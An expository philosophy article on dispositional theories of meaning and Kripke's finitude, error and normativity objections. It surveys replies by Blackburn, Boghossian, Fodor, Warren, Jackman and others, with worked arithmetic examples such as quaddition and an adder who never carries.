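# Dispositional accounts of meaning and the finitude, error and normativity objections

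## What is the dispositional account of meaning, and what question does it answer?

A dispositional account of meaning, also called dispositionalism, is a theory of what makes it true that a person means one thing and not another by a word. On this account, what a speaker means by a word, or which rule she follows in using it, consists in how she is disposed to respond, for example which objects she would call "green" or what answers she would give to sums.

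Most of the debate about the dispositional account goes back to Saul Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which draws a sceptical argument about meaning from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings. Kripke did not claim to report Wittgenstein's own view exactly, so commentators usually attribute the argument to "Kripke's Wittgenstein". Dispositionalism is the most widely discussed attempt to answer the argument directly, and Kripke raised three objections to it.

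### Plus and quus

Kripke asks what fact about a speaker makes it true that she means addition by "+", and not some other function. She has done only finitely many sums, yet we ordinarily suppose that in learning to add she grasped a rule that already determines the answers to sums she has never done.

Suppose that every number she has added so far is below 57. (The figure is arbitrary, since for any finite person there is some number she has not reached.) She now meets 68 + 57 for the first time and answers 125. A sceptic, whom Kripke invents for the purpose, suggests that in the past she used "+" for a different function called quaddition, or "quus" for short. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives its definition, in which ⊕ stands for quus:

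x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

The two functions both give 22 for 12 and 10, because both numbers are below 57 and the first line of quaddition's definition applies. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125, but quaddition gives 5, because neither number is below 57 and the second line applies. If the speaker meant quaddition in the past and wants to go on using "+" as she did before, she should answer 5.

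The sceptic doubts whether a speaker meant addition by "+". He accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, which is true whatever anyone means by a symbol. He grants her perfect memory and full access to every fact about her mind and behaviour, then asks which of them made it true that she meant addition. On the usual reading, if she still cannot identify one, that is because no such fact exists. (Hannah Ginsborg, a philosopher whose own account of meaning draws on dispositions, disagrees and reads the challenge as one about knowledge.) Kripke begins with past meaning because the sceptic and the speaker need words with settled meanings in order to argue at all. But the doubt extends to present meaning, because if nothing made it true that she meant addition in the past, nothing makes it true now.

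Her past answers do not settle whether she meant addition or quaddition, since each is both the sum and the "quum", the value of quaddition. An obvious reply is that, as well as learning from examples, she memorised a general instruction for adding x and y, which is to count out x marbles in one heap and y in another, push the heaps together and count the result. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which matches counting for small heaps and differs from it exactly where quaddition differs from addition. Any instruction defining "count" would use more words, and the sceptic can ask the same question about those. Kripke's sceptic considers and rejects about ten candidate facts in all, including mental images, a special feeling of meaning addition, and the greater simplicity of the addition hypothesis.

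The problem is easy to state with numbers, but it also arises for ordinary words. Reiland (2024) repeats Kripke's example of a "tabair" in *Rule‐Following II*, a survey of recent work. A tabair is a chair found at the base of the Eiffel Tower or a table found anywhere else. If someone has never been to the Eiffel Tower, her past use of "table" may fit tables and tabairs equally well.

### Two conditions on an answer

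Kripke sets two conditions that any answer must meet. The extensionality condition is that whatever constitutes a meaning must fix which uses are correct in every case. For "+", it must single out 4 as the answer to 2 + 2, 110 as the answer to 55 + 55, 125 as the answer to 68 + 57, and so on without end. Quaddition gives the same answers to the first two, which is why a finite list of easy cases is not enough. The condition applies to ordinary words too. If "horse" means horse, it applies correctly to horses on Alpha Centauri and to no cow anywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) treats this condition as uncontroversial, and it is hard to see how anyone could drop it, since a sound that nobody could use incorrectly would have no meaning.

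The normativity condition requires whatever constitutes a meaning to show why the speaker should respond, or is justified in responding, in one way and not another. Kripke's thought is that when we answer 125, something about what we meant is supposed to justify the answer, so that it is not "an unjustified leap in the dark".

Philosophers disagree about how much this second demand requires. Some take it to mean that meaning places obligations on speakers, others that a speaker's grasp of a meaning must guide her use of the word, and others that she must be able to know what justifies her use. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, starts from a much weaker claim, that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use and that one must be able to read those conditions off whatever constitutes the meaning. Stated this way, the normativity condition is close to the extensionality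 condition.

Lawson (2025), in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, divides the same requirements into four constraints. A meaning must cover indefinitely many cases (infinity) and allow for mistaken use (error), and the speaker must have access to it (access) and be guided by it (guidance). Infinity and error fit most naturally under extensionality, and access and guidance under the richer readings of normativity.

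### What a disposition is

A disposition is a property of responding in a certain way to a certain stimulus. For example, a fragile glass is disposed to break when something strikes it. The blow is the stimulus and the breaking is the manifestation. A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks.

The standard first attempt to say what this amounts to is the simple conditional analysis:

A thing is disposed to do M when S happens if and only if it would do M if S happened.

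According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all explicitly endorsed the simple conditional analysis, which defines a disposition by what a thing would do if a stimulus occurred. Rudolf Carnap had earlier tried to introduce "soluble" with the rule that if a thing is put into water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. That rule leaves open whether a sugar lump that stays dry is soluble. The simple conditional analysis covers the dry lump too, because it concerns what the lump would do in water. The analysis has known counterexamples, such as "finkish" dispositions, which vanish as soon as the stimulus arrives (Lewis 1997, *Finkish Dispositions*), but the simplest dispositional theories of meaning still rely on it.

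### The simple dispositional account

Applied to "+", the analysis yields the theory that Kripke takes as his target:

A speaker means addition by "+" if and only if, for any numbers x and y, she would answer with their sum if asked "x + y = ?".

She means quaddition if and only if she would answer with the quum. Before anyone asks her about 68 + 57, her past answers don't cover the case, but it is already true that she would say 125 if asked. That fact distinguishes meaning addition from meaning quaddition as Kripke first defines it.

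The dispositionalist holds that meaning addition consists in being disposed to give sums. This is a stronger claim than the sensible one that a person's dispositions are good evidence of what she means. A doctor can treat a fever as evidence of an infection without thinking that the infection consists in the fever.

The account is appealing because it covers cases the speaker has never met, which past use and memorised examples do not. It relies only on a kind of property that we already accept in glasses and sugar lumps. Guardo (2021), a critic of the view, grants that it develops the intuitive idea that a word's meaning is a matter of how speakers are disposed to use it, and that it suits philosophers who want to fit meaning into the natural world. The dispositions also have a plausible origin. A child tries out the word "table", her parents praise her when she says it of tables and correct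 her when she says it of chairs, and after a while she says it of tables she has never seen before. Dispositionalists also avoid the main alternative for those who believe in facts about meaning, which is to treat meaning addition as a basic state of mind that nothing else explains. Kripke conceded that this alternative might be irrefutable, but he called the move "desperate" and the state itself "completely mysterious".

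### Forms of the account

The formula for "+" concerns dispositions to answer questions. For a word like "cat", the corresponding disposition is to apply the word, so a speaker means cat by "cat" if she is disposed to apply it to cats. Most theories in the literature are more elaborate, and they differ over which dispositions count and whether meaning belongs to public words or to symbols in the mind.

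Causal or informational theories focus on the link between a symbol and the things that prompt its use. In Boghossian's basic version, a person's mental symbol "horse" expresses whatever property she is disposed to apply it to. Fred Dretske, Dennis Stampe and Jerry Fodor have all developed such theories. Warren Goldfarb complained that Kripke had overlooked them. Boghossian replied that they are essentially a kind of dispositional theory, so Kripke's arguments apply to them too, and that Kripke's arithmetical example had merely hidden the connection.

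Conceptual-role theories instead explain an expression's meaning by the part it plays in a person's reasoning. On this view, what someone means by "and" depends on her readiness to infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", and to infer the joint claim from the two separate ones. Hartry Field and Ned Block are among their defenders. Kripke's own example, addition, is closer to these theories, since working out a sum is reasoning and involves no object that "+" could label.

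Paul Horwich's use theory is more selective. It picks out the one regularity in a speaker's responses that explains the rest, instead of counting all responses equally. Katzav's *Horwich on Meaning and Use* (2004) describes the core of the theory as the idea that a word's overall use stems from its "basic acceptance property", which is roughly the fact that speakers regularly accept certain sentences containing the word in certain circumstances. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Horwich's book *Reflections on Meaning* gives the example of "bachelor", for which the basic regularity is our acceptance of "The bachelors are the unmarried men".

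Philosophers disagree about whether theories of word meaning and theories of thought face the same challenge. Boghossian argued in 1989 that the challenge succeeds against both or neither, because either words get their meaning from thoughts or thoughts get their content from words. Reiland thinks this argument is too hasty. People use words intentionally, so a theory of word meaning has to explain how a meaning guides its user. The mind's most basic representing cannot be an intentional action, so it needs no such guidance. Reiland adds that most current dispositionalists are in fact offering theories of mental content.

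These theories, at least in the versions Kripke attacks, all aim to be reductive, which means explaining meaning without using notions such as meaning, belief or correctness. A reductive theorist cannot say that a speaker means horse by "horse" because she is disposed to apply the word to whatever she believes to be a horse, since the content of that belief needs explaining as much as the meaning of the word does. Nor can the theorist say that she means addition by "+" because she is disposed to use the sign correctly, or as she intends.

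The word "sum" in the formula for "+" is acceptable by this standard, because the theorist uses it to describe which numbers the speaker gives, without presupposing that she has addition in mind. "Asked" and "answer" need more care, and a strict version would mention only the sounds or marks that reach her and the ones she produces in return. Even that version may assume some rule-following. Reiland reports an argument by Lane (2022) that a noise counts as an instance of the word "table" only because speakers follow a rule for grouping different sounds together. Reiland doubts that the problem carries over to mental symbols.

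### Kripke's three objections

Two of Kripke's objections, finitude and error, concern the extensionality condition. The third concerns normativity, and Kripke thought almost all objections to the account came down to it.

The finitude objection starts from the fact that, for most pairs of numbers, a speaker would die or lose track before she could give any answer. If quaddition is redefined to differ from addition only for such pairs, it fits her dispositions just as well as addition does, so nothing in those dispositions makes it true that she means addition rather than quaddition.

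The error objection concerns people who are disposed to make systematic mistakes, such as someone who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions fix what she means, then 28 is the right answer for the odd function she means by "+", and she has made no mistake.

The normativity objection is that a disposition is a fact about what a speaker will or would answer, while meaning addition by "+" bears on what she should answer. Even if she were disposed to give the sum every time, the fact that she was going to say 125 would not by itself justify that answer.

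## Are a speaker's dispositions too limited to fix an infinite rule?

The simple dispositional account requires that a speaker who means addition would give the sum of any two numbers if asked. Kripke's finitude objection is that this is false for nearly all pairs of numbers.

Reading a ten-billion-digit numeral aloud at one digit a second would take about 317 years. A speaker asked to add such a number would die before the question ended, so it is not true that she would answer with the sum. In *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, Boghossian (2015) calls a number "inaccessible" if it is too large for a speaker to take in or calculate with. The limit differs between speakers, but only finitely many numbers are accessible to any mortal speaker.

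Taken literally, then, the dispositional formula for "+" is true of nobody. The obvious repair is to restrict it to sums that the speaker could complete. Kripke's next step is to redefine quaddition so that it exploits this restriction:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are small enough for the speaker to have any disposition to add them

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Her disposition to answer 125 to 68 + 57 counts against the original version of quaddition but not this one. This version differs from addition only for inaccessible numbers, where she has no answer to give, so the restricted formula fits both functions equally well. The sceptic can also construct infinitely many such functions by replacing 5 with other numbers.

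Better notation does not remove the problem. "Ten to the power of ten billion" takes a few seconds to say, and it names a number with more than ten billion digits. But Boghossian points out that some numbers will be out of reach in any notation, and that speakers have to learn exponentiation through a definition, whose words must already have settled meanings. Jackman, in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, notes that the numbers don't have to be large, since two numbers between 1 and 2 are just as far out of reach if their decimals are long enough.

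The objection also applies outside arithmetic. There are only finitely many dogs, but "dog" applies to every possible dog and to nothing else, and no speaker could respond to all of those cases.

### Can a finite thing have infinitely many dispositions?

Simon Blackburn replied in 1984 that even ordinary objects have endless dispositions. A glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it here or there, at this angle or that one, today or next week. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rule-following illustrates his point with the star system Alpha Centauri. A glass would decay long before anyone could get it there, yet it still seems disposed to break if someone struck it there.

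Blackburn credited speakers with what he called extended dispositions. When a sum is too long for a speaker to work out, the answer that counts is the one she would accept if she repeated, as many times as the sum requires, procedures she is already disposed to use. She need not be disposed to repeat them that many times.

Boghossian agrees that a finite thing can have infinitely many dispositions, but says we have to examine each case on its merits. We can imagine a glass breaking under each of an endless series of blows, each slightly harder than the last, or breaking on Alpha Centauri, without changing the sort of object it is. But to imagine a speaker taking in arbitrarily large numbers, we have to change the speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supposes that she would need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but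 nobody would conclude from this that she has the potential to be world champion.

This seems a good answer to the comparison with the glass, but it doesn't address Blackburn's other idea, that large sums only require the speaker to repeat what she can already do. Philosophers have since developed that idea in more detail. Some defenders instead accept that the speaker needs greater powers than she has.

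### Idealised speakers and ideal gases

Scientists often describe how things would behave under conditions that never occur. A dispositionalist could likewise say that, other things being equal, a speaker who means addition would give the sum of any two numbers.

Kripke considered this reply and asked what "other things being equal" means. It might mean that the speaker would give the sum if her brain had enough extra matter and she lived long enough. He answered that we have no idea what would happen to such a person. She might go insane, or start to answer in a quus-like way. We could add that the extra brain matter lets her carry out her intentions about "+", and then she would certainly give the sum if she intended addition. But that version assumes the fact the account is meant to explain.

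Jerry Fodor replied in 1990 that physics would fail Kripke's test as well. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas on the assumption, among others, that its molecules are perfectly elastic. Physicists can use the law even though nobody knows what the world would be like if molecules were perfectly elastic. In Fodor's view, psychologists are equally entitled to a law about speakers with unlimited memory, even if they can't describe in full what such a speaker would be like.

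In "Fodor v. Kripke" (2005), Martin Kusch objected that idealisations such as unlimited memory depart from normal scientific method. He also raised a version of what Podlaskowski calls the multiplicity problem in "Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism" (2012). There are many ways to enlarge a speaker's powers. One enlarged speaker always gives the sum, while another gives the sum up to some enormous number and answers 5 after that. The only apparent reason to prefer the first is that the actual speaker means addition, but this again assumes what the account has to explain.

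Kowalenko (2009), in *How (not) to think about idealisation and ceteris paribus-laws*, defends the dispositionalist against Kusch. ("Ceteris paribus" is Latin for "other things being equal".) Kowalenko argues that Kusch misunderstands what idealised laws are for, and that they isolate and describe one of the processes at work rather than approximate how people or events actually behave. If so, a law that assumes unlimited memory could still truly describe a process in an ordinary speaker.

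Fodor has a fair answer to Kripke's complaint about our ignorance. Even Boghossian thinks the complaint proves less than Kripke wanted. It shows only that nobody can now assert that an enlarged speaker would answer with sums. That claim could still be true, and scientists could one day discover that it is.

Boghossian's objection would hold even if we knew how a speaker with far greater powers would answer. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but that does not give any actual tortoise a disposition to overtake hares. We can legitimately ask how a speaker would answer when sober and well rested, because she would still be using her own powers. But how someone with far greater powers would answer is a fact about a different sort of creature, and the account has to explain what the speaker means as she is. Even if we credited her with the enlarged speaker's disposition,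 she would still be disposed to die before answering, and the theorist would have to say which of the two dispositions fixes her meaning.

Kowalenko's idea of isolating a process is the best of these replies because it gives the speaker no new powers. But it requires that she already have a process that handles numbers of any length.

### Building large sums from small steps

The usual school method of adding looks like such a process. Suppose a very long sum has a column with 6 above 1 and, just to its right, a column with 7 above 5. With no carry coming in, the speaker adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1. She then adds 6, 1 and the carried 1, and writes 8. She does this the same way whether the columns are near the right-hand end or a billion places to the left.

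Each column contains two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. A speaker can easily have a disposition for each of them. Those dispositions would generate the sum of any two numbers if she also started at the right, moved left one column at a time, and stopped when the digits ran out. Neil Tennant, building on a suggestion by Jon Cogburn, argued in 1997 that this is all we should demand of her. To find out whether she means addition, we show her any stretch of a calculation and ask whether it is correct.

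According to Reiland, Jared Warren (2020) similarly answers the finitude objection by attributing to speakers complex dispositions composed of simple ones. On this view, someone can be disposed to add two ten-billion-digit numbers because she is disposed to perform the steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Warren admits that solving the finitude problem, understood as a problem about what makes a speaker's meaning determinate, depends on solving the error problem. He approaches the error problem through the speaker's stable responses in normal conditions.

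It is not obvious that anyone can compose the steps without assuming a rule. She would not in fact go on repeating them to the end, since at one column a second she would be less than a third of the way through after a hundred years. A theorist who says instead that she ought to go on repeating them has assumed that she is following the rule for addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar criticism of Blackburn, since to "use a procedure" is already to follow a rule. At this stage he can say only that her answers conform to addition in the cases she can manage, and in those cases they also conform to the new quaddition.

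Podlaskowski, who is sympathetic to dispositionalism, finds two further gaps. The first, the combination problem, is that adding requires a speaker to take the columns in the right order as well as to get each one right. Someone with a wandering mind and almost no working memory might add any single column correctly but never complete a sum. We are all in that position when a sum is long enough, so we lack the disposition to combine the steps even if we are disposed to perform each one.

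Podlaskowski's other gap, the input problem, concerns words whose use does not break down into small steps. One rule for "and" lets us infer "p and q" from the sentences p and q. If p is too long for anyone to read, there seems to be no smaller task the speaker could do instead.

A defender might look for the rule in the speaker's brain rather than her behaviour. C. B. Martin and John Heil suggested in 1998 that a person's disposition to add covers numbers of any size, and that only a separate capacity for taking numbers in is limited. A related reply treats this limit as a mask, which stops a disposition from showing itself. Boghossian compares Martin and Heil's proposal to a Turing machine, an idealised computer in which a table of instructions is separate from the tape that holds the input. The table alone determines which function the machine computes, however short the tape is. If one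 part of the speaker's brain worked like the table, she would be adding even though she could only take in numbers up to a certain size.

Boghossian replies that this part of the brain is also finite and will eventually give out, so we still have to ask which rule it embodies. He uses an example from Edward Stabler. A wire that puts out as many electrical pulses as it receives computes the identity function, which gives back whatever number goes in. Suppose the wire fails after the 57th pulse. We would normally say it computed the identity function and then broke. But an engineer could have wanted a device that stops at 57, and then a 58th pulse would be the malfunction. The wire's physics is the same in both cases. What it computes depends on what counts as normal operation, which for a machine depends on its designer's intentions. A speaker's brain has no designer, and Boghossian doubts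 that natural selection could determine what counts as its normal operation, because numbers that no human can reach make no difference to survival.

Another proposal, from Podlaskowski, is to leave the speaker's limits out of the description, which Podlaskowski calls abstraction rather than idealisation. A physicist who treats the weight on a pendulum as having no size is idealising, because she replaces a true value with a false one, whereas she is abstracting if she simply doesn't mention the pendulum's temperature. A theorist could give a speaker's memory many false values but can leave it out in only one way, so the multiplicity problem does not arise. The model keeps the traits that make the speaker competent with "+" and omits those that only affect her performance, such as memory and attention.

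This assumes that competence and memory are separable. Podlaskowski acknowledges that this might be false of a neural network, where memory depends on the same connections that do the calculating. But he cites Kowalenko's survey of research on mental arithmetic, which suggests that researchers can isolate the subsystems people use to calculate from those responsible for memory capacity.

Those findings would help, but they may not be enough. We can ignore a pendulum's temperature because it has no bearing on the swing we want to explain, but memory affects whether a speaker answers and what she answers. To ignore memory, we need a reason to treat her breakdown on long sums as a failure to apply her rule rather than as the point where the rule changes. Podlaskowski expects scientists to find such a reason without assuming what any word means. Stabler's wire suggests this will be hard, since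 the same physical facts fit both descriptions.

### How much does the objection leave undetermined?

Jackman thinks the finitude objection raises a real issue but does not lead to a properly sceptical conclusion. Kripke allows the dispositionalist to use only dispositions to give complete answers, but Jackman holds that all of a speaker's dispositions contribute to what she means, and some of them concern inaccessible numbers. If we show her a vast numeral that ends in 7 and ask her to add 1, she will change the 7 to an 8 without reading the rest. If we show her two such numerals with 5 written underneath as their sum, she will say there has been an error. These dispositions are enough to count against the redefined quaddition.

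Jackman admits that other rivals are harder to exclude, such as a function whose value differs from the true sum by a single digit. Tennant's suggestion about checking stretches of a calculation helps here. Suppose that someone has written out a whole sum along with its carries. Number the columns from the right. In column i, let a and b be the two digits, c the carry coming in and s the digit written below. The sum is correct if and only if the first carry is 0, any final carry appears as the leading digit of the answer, and every column satisfies

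aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ = sᵢ + 10cᵢ₊₁

If one digit of the answer is wrong, this test fails somewhere, however the carries are filled in. A speaker who looked there would reject what she saw within seconds, without knowing how far along the numeral she was. She could also check the columns in any order, so the combination problem, which concerns producing a sum, does not affect checking a sum. A similar test may work for "and", since she could compare any short stretch of an enormous sentence with the matching stretch of the conclusion.

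So a mortal speaker does have dispositions that bear on sums she could never complete. The sceptic can still say that 5 is the right answer for very long numerals and that she is mistaken when she rejects it. The column test doesn't refute him, because the theorist decided that an answer is correct when it passes the test in every column, and the sceptic can propose that this holds only up to a certain length. David Lewis would have favoured the theorist's version on the ground that adding is more natural than quadding, and so a better candidate for what she means. But the sceptic has had to change his complaint from saying that she has no dispositions about inaccessible numbers to saying that the ones she has are mistakes. This would explain why Warren makes a solution to the finitude problem depend on a solution to the error problem.

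Boghossian draws a much stronger conclusion from finitude. He argues that if what we mean is determinate, meaning does not even supervene on dispositions, so two speakers could differ in what they mean without differing in any disposition. Many philosophers who give up on defining meaning in terms of dispositions still accept supervenience. But if a speaker's dispositions fit both addition and the new quaddition, and make it the case that she means addition, then anyone with the same dispositions also means addition. To mean quaddition by an undefined symbol, a person would have to answer differently about numbers within her reach. Addition and quaddition agree on those numbers, so she could mean quaddition only by giving answers that depart from it, which is absurd. It would follow that no human being could mean quaddition by such a symbol, and Boghossian sees nothing about addition that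 could explain why.

Jackman replies that the two speakers would differ in other ways. Someone who meant the new quaddition would need to find out how long a numeral was before changing its last digit, and we feel no such need. Boghossian considers dispositions other than those to give answers, including dispositions to check and revise one's work, but holds that they end at the same numbers. Jackman's examples suggest that some do not. His reply is persuasive against Boghossian's argument as it stands, although it does not show that every rival to addition would produce such a difference. Reinikainen, in *Kripkenstein semanttista realismia vastaan* ("Kripkenstein against semantic realism"), maintains that the finitude problem is still open despite several attempts to solve it.

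The finitude objection refutes the simple dispositional account, since nobody is disposed to give the sum of every pair of numbers. It also shows that a speaker's dispositions to give complete answers don't determine which of infinitely many functions she means, because these functions all agree on the numbers she can work with. It doesn't support the original suggestion that 5 might be the right answer to 68 + 57, because she is disposed to say 125.

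The sceptic needs a further premise to conclude from this that she means nothing by "+", namely that a word has no meaning unless its meaning settles every case. The extensionality condition, read strictly, comes close to this. But Jackman points out that our use of "red" doesn't draw an exact line between the red things and the rest, and our use of "table" doesn't settle how many atoms a table can lose before it stops being one. Few philosophers conclude that those words are meaningless. Jackman grants that indeterminacy is harder to accept in arithmetic, where we expect every sum to have one right answer, but here it would affect only sums that no speaker could work out.

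## How can a dispositional account tell a mistake from a different meaning?

Kripke's error objection applies even to sums that a speaker can finish in seconds. People get some of these sums wrong, and a few people do so systematically. If what a speaker means consists in how she is disposed to answer, it is hard to see how an answer she regularly gives could be a mistake.

### The adder who never carries

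Suppose a speaker adds column by column but always forgets to carry. Asked for 19 + 19, she adds 9 and 9, writes the 8 of 18 and drops the 1. Then she adds 1 and 1, writes 2, and answers 28.

Her answers fit a function that we can write down. Number the columns from the right, starting with 0. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the digits in column i, and let column n be the leftmost. If ⊞ stands for her function, then

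x ⊞ y = (aₙ + bₙ) × 10ⁿ + Σ (last digit of aᵢ + bᵢ) × 10ⁱ, for i from 0 to n − 1

She writes the whole total in the leftmost column because she has no further column to carry to. For 19 and 19 the function gives 2 × 10 + 8 = 28, and for 68 and 57 it gives 11 × 10 + 5 = 115. It agrees with addition whenever no column except the leftmost adds up to more than 9, as with 12 + 10. This is true of 55 percent of all pairs of two-digit numbers, so someone who heard only a few of her answers could easily think she was adding in the ordinary way.

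We want to say that she means addition and adds badly. But on the simple dispositional account, she means whatever function her answers fit, so she means ⊞, and 28 is the right answer to her question. The theorist can't object that she was trying to give the sum because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a dispositionalist has to determine what she means from her answers and can't assume that she means addition in order to mark some of them wrong.

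This verdict about one odd speaker is harder to accept because the same reasoning applies to everybody's mistakes. In 1989 Boghossian gave the example of someone who calls horses "horse" but is also disposed, on a dark enough night, to call a horsey-looking cow "horse". If her word means whatever she is disposed to apply it to, then it means horse or cow, and she was right about the cow. Boghossian objects that the theory gives "horse" the wrong meaning and makes error impossible by definition, since whatever seems right to the speaker is right. Conceptual-role theorists face the same difficulty. Ned Block had written that he was not sure whether such a theorist should look at the inferences people actually make or the ones they ideally would make. Boghossian replies that the inferences people actually make cannot fix meaning, because some of them are bad.

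Other people would answer 38 to 19 + 19, so perhaps a mistake is a departure from what one's community is disposed to say. Crispin Wright defended a view of this kind in 1980. It accounts for the adder who never carries, but not for the person fooled by a cow on a dark night. Boghossian argues that the same cow could fool 17,000 people just like her. Many mistakes are systematic in this way, including the ones magicians rely on. A theorist who looks to the community would still have to separate the dispositions that determine meaning from the dispositions to make mistakes.

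### Optimal conditions and the charge of circularity

The natural repair is to say that only some of a speaker's dispositions fix what she means. The theorist then needs a property shared by all dispositions to use the word correctly and by no others. If the property merely guaranteed correctness, some correct dispositions might lack it, so we would know that "horse" applies to horses, but not whether it also applies to something else.

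Most dispositional theorists suppose that under certain optimal conditions a speaker could not go wrong, so her word means whatever she would apply it to under those conditions. Fred Dretske held that the optimal conditions are those in which she learned the word. Others appeal to evolutionary biology and count conditions as optimal when the speaker's cognitive mechanisms are working as they evolved to.

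It is circular to describe optimal conditions simply as those in which the speaker makes no mistakes. A mistake with "+" is an answer that doesn't fit what the speaker means by it, so we have to know what she means before we can tell which conditions are free of mistakes. Whichever meaning we start with, we will choose the conditions that confirm it. Suppose the adder who never carries does carry when a teacher stands over her. If she means addition, she makes no mistakes when the teacher is there, so those conditions are optimal. But if she means ⊞, her ordinary conditions are optimal and the teacher causes her to make mistakes.

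Kripke dismissed the appeal to ideal conditions in a few lines. Boghossian thought this was too quick, because a theorist might describe those conditions without mentioning mistakes, meanings or intentions. He then tried to show that no such description could succeed.

### Boghossian's argument from background beliefs

Boghossian asks for conditions O that satisfy the following formula for every speaker and every concept R:

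If O obtains, then the speaker judges that something is R only if it is R.

A dispositional theorist has to describe conditions that rule out error, and has to do so without using notions such as meaning or belief. Boghossian argues that this is impossible.

Boghossian first argues that the formula suits some concepts better than others. Perhaps there are conditions in which nobody could be wrong about being in pain. But whether something is square does not depend on anyone's judgement, so it is odd to expect conditions that guarantee correct judgements about squareness. A theorist who needs such conditions for every concept has to treat shape like pain. Boghossian concedes that this will not persuade anyone who doubts that wholly objective properties exist, so he relies on a further argument about how people form beliefs.

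Neil sees a currawong, an Australian bird that looks something like a magpie, and thinks it is a magpie. The light may be perfect and his eyesight excellent, but he makes the mistake because he believes magpies look like that, or that the only birds in the area are magpies. He might even believe that the Pope is always right and has declared this bird a magpie. The list of beliefs that could lead to the mistake is open-ended, because almost any sight can lead to almost any belief in someone with suitable other beliefs.

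Conditions under which Neil could not mistake anything for a magpie would therefore have to exclude every set of beliefs that could mislead him. The theorist cannot list these sets one by one, because there seem to be infinitely many. The theorist could exclude them all at once by stipulating that Neil has no false beliefs that bear on whether something is a magpie, but this describes his states by what they are about. To state the condition in purely physical terms, the theorist would need to know what makes a physical state a belief with one content and not another. Anyone who knew that would already have a reductive theory of content and would not need the dispositional one.

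This is a strong argument against conditions that make error impossible, at least for words like "magpie", but it does not show that a dispositionalist needs error to be impossible. Jerry Fodor's proposal to identify mistakes by their dependence on correct uses was meant to avoid such conditions.

### Warren's normal conditions

Jared Warren tries only to make errors rare enough that they do not affect what a speaker means. *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (Berg, 2025) quotes a passage in which he admits that some "rogue interfering factors" may remain in normal situations and cites Boghossian's argument as a reason not to hope for more.

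Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein’s Monster*, sets out the three notions that Warren combines:

- A situation is normal if nothing inside or outside the speaker is interfering with how her mind works. She is not drunk, exhausted or badly hungover, and the air contains no mind-altering chemicals.
- A disposition is general if she responds in the same way in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant kind.
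- An answer is stable if she tends to return to it when she checks and rechecks.

On Warren's account, a speaker means addition by "+" if and only if, for any two numbers, she has a general disposition in normal situations to give their sum as her stable answer. For calculations too long to finish, Warren relies on the speaker's dispositions to perform the separate steps.

Each condition removes a different kind of error. Answers she gives when drunk do not count, because the situation is not normal. If she slips once while sober, her other answers outweigh the slip. Warren's own example is a man who forgets to carry the 1 at the seventeenth step of a long sum. He has made a mistake in adding, rather than correctly computed some other function, because in normal situations he has a general and stable disposition to carry at that step.

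The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines stability more exactly, as the ratio of a speaker's wrong answers to her right ones tending towards zero as she faces more questions. Taken literally, someone who keeps slipping once in every hundred attempts fails this condition, because her ratio settles at 1 to 99. Guardo's wording is easier to satisfy, since she would still return to the right answer when she checked.

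Warren can describe all this without using the word "mistake", but he needs the notion of interference. Berg points out that a speaker would answer differently without oxygen, and asks why we don't say that oxygen interferes with her thinking. Warren replies that the human mind evolved and developed in air containing oxygen. Berg is unsure how persuasive this is, but it at least gives Warren a reason that does not mention what anyone means by "+".

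Berg also argues that deviant functions can pass Warren's tests. Under one such rule, a speaker should quadd on prime-numbered attempts and add on all others, so the right answer to 68 + 57 is 5 on the second, third, fifth and seventh attempts. The share of primes falls towards zero as numbers grow, from 25 percent of the first 100 numbers to about 8 percent of the first million. An ordinary adder's answers therefore fit this rule in the overwhelming majority of cases, and the ratio of misfits to fits tends towards zero.

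Warren could reply that he is looking for one stable answer to each question, and that the adder's stable answer to 68 + 57 is 125. But someone who really follows Berg's rule, and says 5 on every prime-numbered attempt, would also overwhelmingly give the sum over a long enough run. She would therefore count as an adder who sometimes slips. Any tolerance for rare errors makes it harder to recognise a rule that has rare exceptions.

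A similar problem affects ambiguous words. If someone nearly always uses "bank" for financial institutions, a majority test based on the word's sound would count her rare remarks about river banks as false remarks about financial institutions. Warren could separate the two uses if the speaker had a stable disposition for each, but Berg points out that this may not settle which meaning she has in mind on a particular occasion. When she says that the shop is next to the bank, she might be saying something true about the river bank or something false about a financial institution.

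### Can meaning and normal dispositions come apart?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more general objection to Warren. Suppose Jones has exactly the disposition Warren describes. It seems she could mean addition and be answering correctly, or mean some function like quaddition and be answering incorrectly. There are infinitely many such alternatives to addition, and Warren's normal conditions would have to guarantee that she means none of them. According to the entry, it is unclear how the conditions could do this unless the theorist stipulates in them that Jones means addition.

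As it stands, this objection assumes that someone could have the disposition and still mean something other than addition by "+". Warren denies this because he thinks that meaning addition consists in having the disposition. Similarly, a chemist who holds that water is H₂O does not have to find conditions that stop a glass of H₂O from being some other substance. To refute an account of what meaning consists in, we need a case in which it is independently plausible that what a speaker means does not match her normal dispositions.

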